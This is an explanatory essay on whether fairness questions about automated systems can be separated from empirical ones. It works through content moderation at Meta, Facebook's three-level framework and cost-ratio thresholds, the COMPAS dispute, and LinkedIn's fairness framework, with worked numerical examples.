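# Can fairness questions about a product be separated from empirical questions about how the system works?

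## The question and what it would mean to separate the two

Automated systems now help decide which posts stay on a social network, which applicants a recruiter sees first and who gets a loan. Researchers who study fairness examine whether these systems treat individuals and groups as they should. This work involves both normative and empirical questions. Normative questions are about what ought to be done, or whose interests should count for how much. Empirical questions, such as how often a system makes mistakes, can be settled by observation or measurement.

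Some large companies have tried to separate fairness questions from empirical ones. In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) describe a Facebook team's attempt to "disentangle" normative questions about the design of products and policies from empirical questions about how systems perform. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2023) make a related distinction between equal treatment by the AI and the equity of the product as a whole. Whether such distinctions can be maintained depends a good deal on what "separate" means.

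### A system that removes harassing posts

Bakalar and colleagues work through the case of a system that removes posts that break a platform's rule against bullying and harassment. Human reviewers, whom they call labelers, compare posts with the written rule. Their verdicts lead directly to removals and also serve as training data for a machine-learning model, which passes suspicious posts to the reviewers and removes the most obvious cases by itself. Whoever runs such a system faces questions like these:

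- What counts as harassment?
- How many wrongful removals are tolerable?
- Does the model err more often on one group's posts than on another's?

What counts as harassment is largely a normative question, and answering it involves many choices. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, protects private individuals more than public figures, and it treats anyone with over a million followers as a public figure. Cursing at a private adult breaks the policy only if that adult reports it. Research on who gets hurt by what can inform these choices, but no measurement could have shown Meta that the threshold should be one million followers rather than half a million.

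How many wrongful removals are tolerable is also a normative question, though it sounds much like the empirical question of how many there are. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put wrongful removals at about one in ten removals across all the company's rules, and at fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. For the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* states that around 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. Whether these rates are good enough is a separate question, and so is which denominator to use, since the same mistakes look common as a share of removals and very rare as a share of all posts.

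Whether a model errs more on one group's posts seems to be a question that counting can answer. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. A higher flag rate doesn't necessarily mean more errors, but annotators called a tweet offensive less often when the researchers told them its likely dialect, which suggests that some of the original labels were misreadings. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight models, including older ones such as GPT-4o, on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed as words of affection or pride. All the models did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, and nearly all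 of them agreed with the majority of human annotators on it no more often than would be expected by chance.

Whether it was a mistake to remove a particular post containing a reclaimed slur is hard to classify as either a factual question or a fairness question. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who assembled those 300 posts, had 21 members of the targeted communities annotate them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement within each community was between 0.06 and 0.21. Even when the researchers asked annotators to suppose that the writer belonged to the community, agreement on whether to report a post as hate speech was only 0.18. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, so it cannot show how whole communities divide, but it does show that members of the same community can disagree. What the writer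 meant and how readers took it are factual questions. But suppose most members would leave the post up and a few find it degrading. Counting them establishes how many are on each side, but somebody still has to decide whether the majority should prevail, and any error rate that includes such posts depends on a decision of that kind.

### The is–ought gap

The philosophical basis for sorting questions this way is a passage in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume remarked that writers on morals pass without notice from statements joined by "is" to statements joined by "ought", and it seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" that the second kind could be deduced from the first. On the usual reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* sets beside several rivals, he meant that no evaluative conclusion follows logically from purely factual premises.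 Some interpreters think he meant only that people cannot first discover right and wrong without feeling, and that they may afterwards reason from facts to moral conclusions. On the usual reading, facts alone cannot establish whether the harassment system is fair. Suppose an audit shows that harmless posts by one group are removed twice as often as harmless posts by another. Concluding that the system is unfair requires a further premise, perhaps that people who have broken no rule ought to run the same risk of removal whatever their group. Most readers will supply that premise without noticing, but some people reject it, as the dispute over criminal risk scores below will show. Facts still matter, since a verdict on fairness usually needs plenty of them.

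### Four meanings of "separate"

Two questions are separate in meaning when they are different questions, even if answering one requires answering the other. "How many posts did the system wrongly remove last month?" and "How many wrongful removals are acceptable?" are separate in this sense, because a person can know the number without having a settled view about what is acceptable. The is–ought gap supports only this kind of separation.

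Two questions are separate in knowledge when someone can answer each without first answering the other. An analyst can count how many removals users appealed without having an opinion about what harassment is. Measuring the amount of harassment on Facebook, however, requires first deciding what to count. According to the harassment page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the company's figure covers only cases that can be judged without a deeper understanding of context. The measured amount rose in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta attributed the rise largely to changes that included better training for its reviewers.

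Separation in time means people can settle the fairness question first, then build the system and check it. A platform might decide in January that at most one removal in twenty may be wrongful, build a model in the spring, and test it against that limit in June.

Separation in staffing means that different people can work on the two questions. For example, policy staff write the harassment rule, and engineers measure how closely the model follows it.

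The first of these does not imply the rest. Two questions can be different even if separate teams cannot answer them one after the other. "How many tall people are in this room?" is a different question from "How tall is tall?", but nobody can count the tall people before fixing a height. "What should we spend on a house?" differs from "What do houses cost?", but a family that set its budget before looking at any prices would probably have to set it again. Assigning the questions to different people can also fail. A reviewer who meets a kind of post that the people who wrote the rule never imagined may have to decide both what the rule should cover and whether this post falls under it, in a single judgment.

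Different people can also handle the two kinds of question even when the empirical answer depends on a normative choice. An engineer who cannot count harassing posts without a definition can get the definition from somebody else. Bakalar and colleagues check labelers in this way. An expert in applying the written policy judges a subset of the posts, and the team treats the expert's verdicts as correct when counting the labelers' errors. The people counting don't need to judge whether the policy is good. However, the count measures only how far labelers stray from the policy, so labelers who faithfully applied a badly drawn rule would get a perfect result.

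Even if measurement depends on value judgments, it does not follow that the same people must answer both the fairness questions and the empirical ones. If separate teams answer them, each team may still need the other's answers.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A model of this kind gives each post a score, which is higher the more likely the post is to be harassing. The decision threshold is the score at which the system acts. A harmless post that the system removes is a false positive, and a harassing post that it leaves up is a false negative. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that lowering the threshold to catch more hate speech on Twitter filled the output with false positives.

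The base rate is the share of a group's posts that are harassing. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the system removes, and the false negative rate is the share of harassing posts that it misses. The invented counts below describe 1,000 posts from each of two groups. The model scores each post either high or low, and the system removes every post scored high.

| | Group A | Group B |
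|---|---|---|
| Harassing posts (base rate) | 200 (20%) | 125 (12.5%) |
| Removed, harassing | 160 | 80 |
| Removed, harmless (false positives) | 40 | 20 |
| Left up, harassing (false negatives) | 40 | 45 |
| Left up, harmless | 760 | 855 |
| False positive rate | 40 of 800 (5%) | 20 of 875 (2.3%) |
| False negative rate | 40 of 200 (20%) | 45 of 125 (36%) |
| Harassing share of high-score posts | 80% | 80% |
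| Harassing share of low-score posts | 5% | 5% |

Predictive parity requires that people with the same score have the same real outcomes whatever their group. The model meets this requirement, since a high score means an 80% chance of harassment in both groups and a low score means 5%. (*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls this condition calibration and reserves "predictive parity" for a requirement on everyone above the threshold taken together. Because it has only two scores, the model satisfies both.) Error-rate parity requires that groups have equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates, and the model has neither. A harmless post from group A is more than twice as likely to be removed as one from group B.

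Better engineering short of perfect prediction would not remove the conflict. Chouldechova gives an equation that holds for any such system, where p is the base rate, PPV the share of removed posts that really were harassing, and FPR and FNR the two error rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

When two groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect, their positive predictive values, false positive rates and false negative rates cannot all match. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers on educational and employment tests ran into conflicts of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s. It also proves that when two groups' data differ, a model that passes any finite list of criteria will still violate some other criterion.

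The conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be labeled high-risk as white defendants who also did not. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both claims were accurate. In the data Chouldechova analyzed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool whose scores meant the same thing for both groups had to have some difference in error rates. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, suggest that equal error rates are closer to the viewpoint of the people being judged, and that predictive parity, the property Northpointe defended, is closer to the decision-maker's. The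 choice between these viewpoints cannot be made from the data alone.

A designer can bring the groups' error rates together by giving each group its own threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the first group's. The system then acts against some people in the second group but not against people in the first group with the same score.

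### Who has a stake in the answer

The question matters to engineers partly because it affects what they are responsible for. Jain and colleagues write that AI practitioners need clarity about which fairness expectations they should meet within the AI itself. An engineer who picks a threshold without instructions has chosen whose mistakes matter more, even if no one intended it. Policy staff and product owners worry instead that a choice that belongs to them will be hidden in a technical setting. The answer also determines who should fix a problem. Bakalar and colleagues would send a rule that is too narrow back to policy staff and a badly performing model to the engineers, while a product with the wrong goals may need its leadership to move resources.

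Auditors need to know what standard they are auditing against. Chance and Chang tested WildGuard, a filter built mainly for conversations with chatbots. It flagged every reclaimed use of a slur as harmful and gave no category of harm. An outsider can't tell whether a system like that has misapplied a reasonable rule or correctly applied a bad one.

The people whose posts are removed are in the same position, with more to lose. In the fall of 2026, Meta's platforms restricted the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the US protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time, Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Calling a removal an error blames the system and leaves the rule unquestioned. Meta employees have complained that its AI moderation misses nuance and takes down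 posts it should not, according to Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The company replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans. Both could be true, since a system can make fewer mistakes on average and still handle the hard posts badly. A lower error rate also does not help a user who objects to the rule itself, because a removal that follows the rule does not count as a mistake.

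## Facebook's division into product, policy and implementation

Bakalar and colleagues look for unfairness at three levels: product, policy and implementation. They organize fairness work this way because users' complaints differ in kind, and different people inside the company can address them. For example, a user who objects to a rule has a different complaint from a user whose harmless post the system misread.

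Product questions are about what the product is for, such as whether its goals are consistent with treating people fairly and how it should balance stakeholders' interests. Policy questions are about the written rules that turn an organization's values into instructions. For example, a team might ask whether a rule against some kind of behavior takes enough account of what particular groups go through. Implementation questions are about performance, such as whether labelers apply the policy correctly and whether the model strikes the intended balance between false positives and false negatives for every group.

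In the harassment system, the product question is whether software should remove posts without human involvement. The policy question is whether the rule should give some groups special protection, and the implementation question is how the software performs on different groups' posts.

Something can go wrong at each of these levels, but the levels do not exactly match the distinction between normative and empirical questions. Bakalar and colleagues say the product level raises both normative and descriptive questions. A policy team cannot decide whether a rule fits a group's experiences without finding out what those experiences are. Only the implementation level is supposed to be entirely empirical, and even there the wording of a question can introduce a standard. Bakalar and colleagues ask whether models achieve "the desired tradeoff" between errors. In *What AI fairness in practice looks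 like at Facebook*, a summary for a wider audience, Facebook (2021) asks instead whether models work "equally well" for all groups or make errors that affect some more than others. This second wording assumes that the standard is equality, which is disputed, whereas the first leaves the standard to whoever chose the trade-off.

The method that goes with the levels has three steps:

1. Catalog the costs and benefits that the system may produce for people in different subgroups, and how these trade off against one another.
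2. Choose explicitly which costs and benefits to prioritize, and for whom.
3. Check that the system achieves the chosen trade-off in practice.

The second step belongs to the product and policy levels and the third to implementation. "Cost" here covers any harm an error does, not only money. Bakalar and colleagues expect teams to repeat the process, including its normative questions, as products and ideas of fairness change.

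### The argument for the split

Bakalar and colleagues give their reasons in several places. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

1. Anyone who picks a threshold or a fairness metric thereby takes a position on whose interests count for how much, whether or not they notice.
2. When engineers take that position inside a technical choice, the people with the authority and knowledge to decide the matter never get to consider it.
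3. Stating the trade-off separately from measuring the system brings the choice into the open.
4. Once the two are apart, a company can tell a badly drawn rule from a badly performing model, and send each to someone who can fix it.

The first premise has mathematical support, which the next part sets out. The others are claims about how organizations behave, and there is less evidence for them. Bakalar and colleagues report that separating the levels made it easier to talk with colleagues who knew less about fairness, but they do not compare teams that used the split with teams that did not. Facebook adds in its summary that the separation lets "the right experts" suggest remedies without creating new problems, but it gives no figures either.

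The argument requires that the questions differ in meaning and that different people can work on them while exchanging answers. None of its premises requires the questions to be independent, and Bakalar and colleagues call the levels "deeply intertwined". A team has to understand a product's goal and rules before it can work out which models to examine. Conversely, if the models show no disparities between groups but people still have concerns about fairness, the team knows to look harder at the product's design and policies. That inference depends on the quality of the measurement, since a check against a badly drawn rule can fail to reveal a problem.

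### From a cost ratio to a threshold

The mathematics starts with a system that gives each case a score and acts on every case scoring at or above a threshold t. Let a false positive cost 1 and a false negative cost c, so that c is the cost ratio. The total cost of the system's errors is

cost(t) = FP(t) + c·FN(t)

where FP(t) and FN(t) are the numbers of false positives and false negatives at that threshold.

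Now raise the threshold very slightly. The system stops acting on the thin slice of cases that were just above it. Write f(t) for how densely cases are packed at that score, and q for the share of them that are true cases. Raising the threshold avoids false positives in proportion to f(t)·(1 − q) and adds false negatives in proportion to f(t)·q, each of which costs c. At the cheapest threshold the saving and the loss cancel out:

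−f(t)·(1 − q) + c·f(t)·q = 0

Dividing by f(t) leaves 1 − q = c·q, and therefore

q = 1/(1 + c)

This q is the implied threshold, the actual share of true cases among people at the score where the system starts to act. If higher scores correspond to higher actual risk, the optimal policy is to act on everyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + c) and nobody below it. The density f(t) drops out of the equation, so this threshold doesn't depend on how many people are at each level of risk or how common true cases are overall.

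The rule predates 2021. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) states in economic terms that the best threshold is where marginal benefits equal marginal costs. Corbett-Davies later co-wrote the Facebook paper. Medical statisticians use the rule too. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, on the evaluation of diagnostic tests, gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* calculates the threshold from the ratio: a ratio of 4 gives a threshold of 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2.

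Bakalar and colleagues also use a ratio of 4 in their main example. A doctor has to decide which patients should have chemotherapy, knowing each patient's level of risk but not who actually has cancer. After consulting experts and the people affected, the doctor concludes that an untreated cancer is four times worse than unnecessary chemotherapy. The patients fall into four risk groups:

| Chance of cancer | Women with cancer | Women without | Men with cancer | Men without |
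|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 in 6 (about 16%) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 25% | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Treating all eight women with a 25% risk means six unnecessary treatments, at a cost of 6. Treating none of them means two missed cancers at 4 each, a cost of 8, so the doctor should treat them. For the six women with a one-in-six risk, treatment costs 5 and no treatment costs 4, so the doctor should not treat them. The threshold for treatment therefore falls between one in six and one in four, which matches the formula's 20%. The same threshold minimizes the cost for the men, even though this cancer affects 22% of them and 26% of the women. However, it leaves 43% of the men's cancers untreated, compared with 22% of the women's, and supporters of error-rate parity would object to that gap.

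A statistician can work out what every possible ratio would lead to without having an opinion on which is right. For the same patients:

| Cost ratio (c) | Treat above | Women: unnecessary treatments | Women: missed cancers | Men: unnecessary treatments | Men: missed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 20% | 11 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 14% | 16 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | 9% | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

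Filling in the table takes only counting and multiplication, but the table doesn't determine which row to choose. Decision curve analysis, the medical method behind the biopsy example, makes this calculation routine. The analyst varies the threshold and at each value calculates the test's net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted according to the threshold. People who disagree about how bad a missed cancer is can then read the same curve at different thresholds. This is good evidence that different people can handle the empirical questions and the value questions, at least where everyone agrees on what counts as a case.

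In the chemotherapy example, either error would harm the patient, so the patient's interests can in principle settle the ratio. Spam filtering is harder because a false positive mostly hurts the person whose post disappears, while a false negative mostly hurts the people who scroll past the spam. Publishers thinking only of their own posts would want almost nothing filtered, and readers would want a more aggressive filter. Bakalar and colleagues suppose that a platform decides a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative. Then c = 0.1 and the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the system should filter a post only if it is at least 91% likely to be spam.

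Bakalar and colleagues add that the ratio need not reflect objective costs. Cancer is worse than getting wet, but an umbrella manufacturer may reasonably give priority to keeping people dry. The platform's ratio therefore expresses how much the company cares about each error, whereas the hospital's was a judgment about what each error does to a patient. Because the arithmetic is the same in both cases, a platform that cared very little about its readers could choose a ratio to match and still pass the implementation check. Any objection would have to be to the product-level choice of ratio, and Bakalar and colleagues would direct it there.

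### When groups should share a threshold

The fairness principle behind Facebook's analyses is that the system should apply the same implied threshold to both groups if the cost of a false positive doesn't depend on the group it affects, and neither does the cost of a false negative. Equal costs give both groups the same c, and therefore the same threshold, 1/(1 + c).

Bakalar and colleagues say that the relative harms of errors will sometimes differ between groups. A platform might decide that wrongly removing a woman's post is worse than wrongly removing a man's. The designers of a criminal justice system might count false positives as more harmful for groups who tend to be treated more harshly later because of a prison record. In the cancer example, the disease might be more aggressive in women. If that raised the women's ratio from 4 to 6, their threshold would fall to 14% and the doctor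 would also treat the women with a one-in-six risk. The share of women's cancers going untreated would then drop from 22% to 11%, while the men's stayed at 43%. On this approach, different thresholds would be right even though they would widen the gap in error rates.

Settling the "if" requires facts, such as how aggressive a cancer is or how courts treat people with a record. It also requires someone to make value judgments, such as how much worse an earlier death is than a course of needless chemotherapy, or whether a platform may favor one group of publishers at all.

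Once somebody has made that decision, the rest is arithmetic, provided everyone accepts the aim of minimizing total cost, which is also a value judgment. A person who thinks fairness depends on how errors are distributed between groups could accept every step of the derivation and still reject the "should" in its conclusion. Bakalar and colleagues defend the aim by arguing that, in the hospital, moving away from the policy that minimizes total cost would make at least one group worse off and the other no better off. That defense is harder to apply to spam, where changing the threshold helps some people at the expense of others.

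### Reading the trade-off from a running system

Many systems never had an explicit cost ratio. Their thresholds come from habit, rules of thumb or mistakes. For these, Bakalar and colleagues turn the formula around:

c = (1 − q)/q

Suppose a hospital gives chemotherapy to women in the two highest-risk groups and to men in the three highest. The lowest-risk women it treats have a 25% chance of cancer, so the ratio of their chance of not having cancer to their chance of having it is 0.75/0.25, or 3. The lowest-risk men it treats have a one-in-six chance of cancer, so their ratio is 5. The hospital is acting as if a missed cancer mattered more in a man than in a woman. Bakalar and colleagues see this as a problem that needs fixing only if the hospital's staff, after thinking about it, don't believe that it does.

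The figures 3 and 5 are less exact than they look, because these patients fall into only four risk groups. Treating women from the 25% group upward is the best policy for any ratio from 3 to 5, which is why a doctor with a ratio of 4 did that. Treating men from the one-in-six group upward is best for any ratio from 5 to 9. The only ratio that would justify both policies is 5, at which it makes no difference whether patients with a one-in-six risk get treatment. So the conclusion that the hospital treats men and women differently still holds, but only narrowly.

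An implied ratio also does not show that anyone holds the corresponding opinion. If the hospital's staff had overestimated men's risk, they would have produced the same pattern even if they believed that all missed cancers were equally bad. The calculation reveals a discrepancy, but people still have to find its cause.

With a real model, the first difficulty is finding q. The decision threshold is in the model's own units, and a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of harassment. Some models' scores do not lie between 0 and 1. Analysts therefore need posts near the threshold whose true status they know. Hardly any posts will score exactly at the threshold, and averaging over a window around it gives a biased answer, because harassment is rare and low scores are much more common than high ones. Suppose 300 posts lie just below the threshold and 60% of them are harassing, while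 100 lie just above it and 80% are. The average over the window is 65%, but the share at the threshold is probably closer to 70%.

Bakalar and colleagues correct for this by fitting a straight line to the posts within a distance d on either side of the cut-off:

Y = β₀ + β₁(s − t) + ε

Y is 1 if a post breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, s is the post's score, and ε is the part of Y that the line does not explain. The fit gives each post a weight of [1 − (|s − t|/d)³]³. The weight is 1 for a post exactly at the cut-off, about 0.67 for a post halfway to the edge of the window, and 0.02 for one nine-tenths of the way out. Because the line accounts for how the share of harassing posts rises with the score, the surplus of low-scoring posts no longer lowers the estimate. The height of the line at the cut-off, β₀, is the estimate of the implied threshold, and Bakalar and colleagues call it the "prevalence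 at the threshold".

The analyst repeats this for each group. A statistically significant difference means the system is not treating errors alike across groups, though somebody has to choose how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts on it. Human labelers produce no scores, so checking them requires inferring their thresholds from their error rates instead.

When a gap appears, Bakalar and colleagues advise against having software adjust the model until the gap goes away. They regard the gap as a symptom, perhaps of too little training data or a badly chosen target variable, and want engineers to look for the cause.

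### Face analysis

The history of face analysis software is the best support for the split. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that an IBM system for classifying faces by gender did badly on people with dark skin, and worst on dark-skinned women. IBM then trained a new system on more varied faces, and the error rate for dark-skinned women reportedly fell by nearly 90%. Bakalar and colleagues point out that later research focused on ethical problems with the tasks themselves, which remain even when the software is accurate for many groups.

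IBM's engineers could address the first problem by collecting more photographs. That would not satisfy someone who thinks software should not sort strangers' faces by gender at all, and greater accuracy might worry that person more. A company that recognized only implementation problems would consider its work finished once the error rates fell. A company that also has a product level at least has a place to consider the remaining objection and someone responsible for answering it.

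The case shows clearly that the two questions are separate in meaning, but measurement raises ethical questions of its own. *Saving Face* (Raji, Buolamwini, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) sets out five ethical concerns about auditing commercial face-processing software. Such audits handle sensitive data and can harm the people they are meant to protect. Whether to collect more photographs of dark-skinned women is partly a question about those women's interests, even though it arises at the implementation level.

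### The framework at Meta since 2021

Most public information about how the framework is used dates from the month it was published. Facebook's *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI* (2021) describes a software tool, launched in 2018, that carries out the implementation-level checks. Engineers supply a model's predictions, the correct labels and the group each case belongs to, and the tool reports how the model performs for each group. Instagram was already using it for the systems that enforce its rules, and Facebook had begun to apply it to advertising. Use was optional, but Facebook said it aimed to require comprehensive fairness assessments eventually. The Responsible AI team advised product teams, which decided how to measure fairness in their own products.

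Outside experts were unimpressed. One expert quoted in VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient* complained of "simply reacting to the 'ground truth' observable in the world". Facebook could reply that it had called the tool a diagnostic and had said that resolving fairness concerns would take ethicists and other stakeholders. The strength of that reply depends on the quality of the work done at the other two levels.

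Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, gives some reason to doubt that work. The tool's documentation included a case study on misinformation and political ideology. It advised that a fair model need not affect conservatives and liberals equally, and should flag more of one side's posts if that side posted more misinformation. According to Hao, the company's policy team had been acting on the opposite view, and once blocked a detector of medical misinformation because of its uneven effect. A former researcher told Hao that the change the team demanded would have left the model with no impact on the problem. Many of the incidents predate Facebook's adoption of the tool, and a spokesperson for the policy team denied any such pattern.

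If Hao's account is right, the problem was that the policy staff had made a value judgment that differed from the one in the documentation. When one side posts more misinformation, insisting on equal impact generally means using different thresholds, and so treating one side's misinformation as less harmful. The framework can reveal that implication, but it gives nobody the power to overrule a policy team that accepts it.

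Another obstacle was that a check by group requires knowing who belongs to which group. Bakalar and colleagues say they sometimes could not run an analysis because they lacked this data. *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (Alao, Bogen and colleagues, 2021), published later that year, described privacy-preserving ways of measuring differences by race that the company was piloting in the United States. Meta (2023) reported progress with these in a review of its responsible AI work. The review mentions neither Fairness Flow nor the three levels, but it does describe a system with a similar division of labor. Under a settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta built software that compares the people who see a housing ad with the people eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery when the two groups differ too much by age, gender or estimated race. The aim came from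 the settlement and engineers built the software to meet it, although the standard was similarity between the two audiences rather than a cost ratio.

In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. Most members were to move to generative AI, according to Computing's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team*. In IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, a company representative says these members would keep supporting responsible AI work across Meta.

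Hundreds of Meta's models use a related method, which has spread much further than anything the company reported in 2021. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which adjusts a model until its scores mean the same thing across a very large number of overlapping groups. If a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance in every group, a single decision threshold gives every group the same implied threshold, which is what Facebook's principle requires when errors are equally harmful across groups. LSE's *Scaling fair and responsible AI*, an account of the university's collaboration with Meta, calls the underlying idea a fairness framework, but engineers seem to have adopted it largely because it makes predictions more accurate. Tax and colleagues found that engineers were unwilling to accept any loss of performance in order to use it.

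They also found that many engineers struggled to say which groups a model should protect and had no guidelines for deciding. In the 2021 framework, choosing the groups to compare comes before measuring a model. If engineers still had no guidance on that choice four years later, the framework had probably not become routine across the company. MCGrad avoids the problem because it needs only a list of characteristics, such as age and country, and searches for badly served groups itself.

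Meta has also publicly changed a trade-off. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that the company raised the thresholds of its automated removal systems, among other changes, to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It reports that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of what people viewed to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to people sharing more of it and partly to the effort to reduce mistakes. This resembles the framework's second step, except that Meta didn't state how much worse it considers a wrongful removal than a missed violation. The size of the change matters because raising an implied threshold from 80% to 90%, for instance, means treating a wrongful removal as nine times as bad as a missed violation instead of four times as bad.

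Outsiders cannot work out the ratio from the accuracy figures that Meta publishes. The latest figure for Facebook, about 91%, is what Meta's *Precision* (2025) calls precision, an average over both clear and doubtful removals. Suppose that of every 1,000 removals, 900 were fairly clear cases and 95% of those were correct, while the other 100 were close to the cut-off and 55% of those were correct. Overall precision would be 91%. Someone who mistook that figure for the implied threshold would conclude that Meta regards a wrongful removal as ten times as bad as a missed violation, although the 55% near the cut-off would imply that Meta treats the two as nearly equal.

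## Whether choosing a fairness measure is an engineering decision

Under Facebook's framework, somebody above the engineers chooses a cost ratio for each system. LinkedIn tried a different way of keeping such choices out of engineers' hands. It gave them one definition of fairness to apply by default and left the rest to product teams. Jain and colleagues, whose corresponding author had earlier co-written Facebook's paper, sum up the arrangement in an equation:

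AI Fairness = Equal AI Treatment + Product Equity

### The two halves of LinkedIn's framework

Jain and colleagues imagine a recruiter whose search returns 80 men and 20 women for a job to which gender is irrelevant. If women make up 20% of the people qualified for the job, someone who cares about equality would check that the software judges women's qualifications as accurately as men's, and then leave the list alone. Someone who cares about equity would ask whether women have faced barriers to getting those qualifications, or whether the requirements exclude women who could do the job, and might want more than 20 women on the list. Raising that number would mean treating candidates differently because of their gender, which the person who cares about equality rejects.

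Jain and colleagues argue that engineers should not settle that disagreement, because engineers often don't know enough about the setting in which people use a product to make consequential trade-offs between definitions of fairness. They add that changing the model is not enough to make a product fair, because its goals, policies and design also matter.

What engineers must check depends on what the system does. If it hands out scarce opportunities, such as places in a ranked list, the default is predictive parity:

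Y ⊥ A | Ŷ

Under this measure, among people with the same score Ŷ, the outcome Y does not depend on their group A. If the system doesn't hand out scarce opportunities, as when a member browses job recommendations, engineers check that it meets a minimum standard of performance for every group. Product equity covers changes meant to improve outcomes for particular groups. For example, LinkedIn tells recruiters when women are underrepresented in a search, and lets them hide candidates' names and photos.

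Engineers who find a gap between groups may not simply use demographic data to close it. They have to follow these steps:

1. Look for the cause of the gap.
2. Try to close it without demographic data, for instance with more training data or better features.
3. If that fails, use demographic data as sparingly as possible, preferably by adjusting scores after the model has produced them.
4. Test the change for harmful side effects, and launch it only if the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

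Jain and colleagues argue that engineers must keep affirmative action out of the model because equity measures need user research and close oversight, and because a model might keep applying an old target after the law or society has changed.

Some of the guidance rests on moral views about how to treat individuals. Jain and colleagues would consider measuring gaps with group data that has random errors added to protect members' privacy. They would not use that data to correct scores, because the company would then knowingly give some members wrong scores.

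### A model that underrated women

The main case study is "People Also Viewed", LinkedIn's second-largest source of profile views, which recommends profiles related to the one a member is looking at. Among women and men with the same score, more connections followed for the women, so the model was scoring women too low.

Women made up 45% of the recommended members, so a shortage of data on women didn't explain the gap. The team also found no features that lacked a justification. It then used a decision tree to sort the data into eight groups according to how badly the model predicted them, and gender was among the features that best separated good predictions from bad ones. Next the team tried to close the gap:

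| Method | Uses gender when scoring members? | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 13.3% |
| Filling in missing values with overall averages | No | 13.2% |
| Adding a large set of other member features | No | 13.1% |
| Choosing features by causal analysis | No | 11.8% |
| Choosing features by an automated "drift" test | No | 10.7% |
| Adding gender as a feature | Yes | 2.8% |
| Adjusting scores by gender afterwards | Yes | 0% |

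The team adopted the last method, which adjusts each group's scores to match its real outcomes. For example, if women with a score of 0.20 made connections 25% of the time, their score would become 0.25. In a live experiment, the adjustment narrowed the gap, and members' actions on profiles, such as clicks, rose by 2%.

Higher scores make women more visible, which could expose them to harassment, so the team compared how women responded with and without the change. The share of connection requests they accepted rose from 20.3% to 23.4%, while their reply rate to messages fell slightly, from 31.3% to 30.6%. Reports of unwanted requests fell from 47 per million to 46, but distinguishing a difference that small from chance would take hundreds of millions of requests in each arm of the experiment. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison is only approximate, because the same woman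 could have an adjusted score in some viewers' lists and not in others.

Jain and colleagues use "equal treatment" to mean that a score has the same meaning for women and men. They argue that adjusting for gender achieves this, even though using gender to treat people equally may look contradictory.

Once the team had defined fairness as predictive parity, experiments could answer most of the remaining questions. A few value judgments remained, such as whether the drop in replies was acceptable, but they were minor compared with the choice of predictive parity. Someone who thinks predictive parity is the wrong goal could still accept every number in the table.

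### What the default decides

That choice is open to an objection with three premises and a conclusion:

1. When groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect, a system that satisfies predictive parity will generally have unequal error rates.
2. A company that makes predictive parity its default therefore partly decides who bears the errors.
3. Who should bear the errors is a normative question.
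4. So the engineering half of the framework already contains an answer to a normative question.

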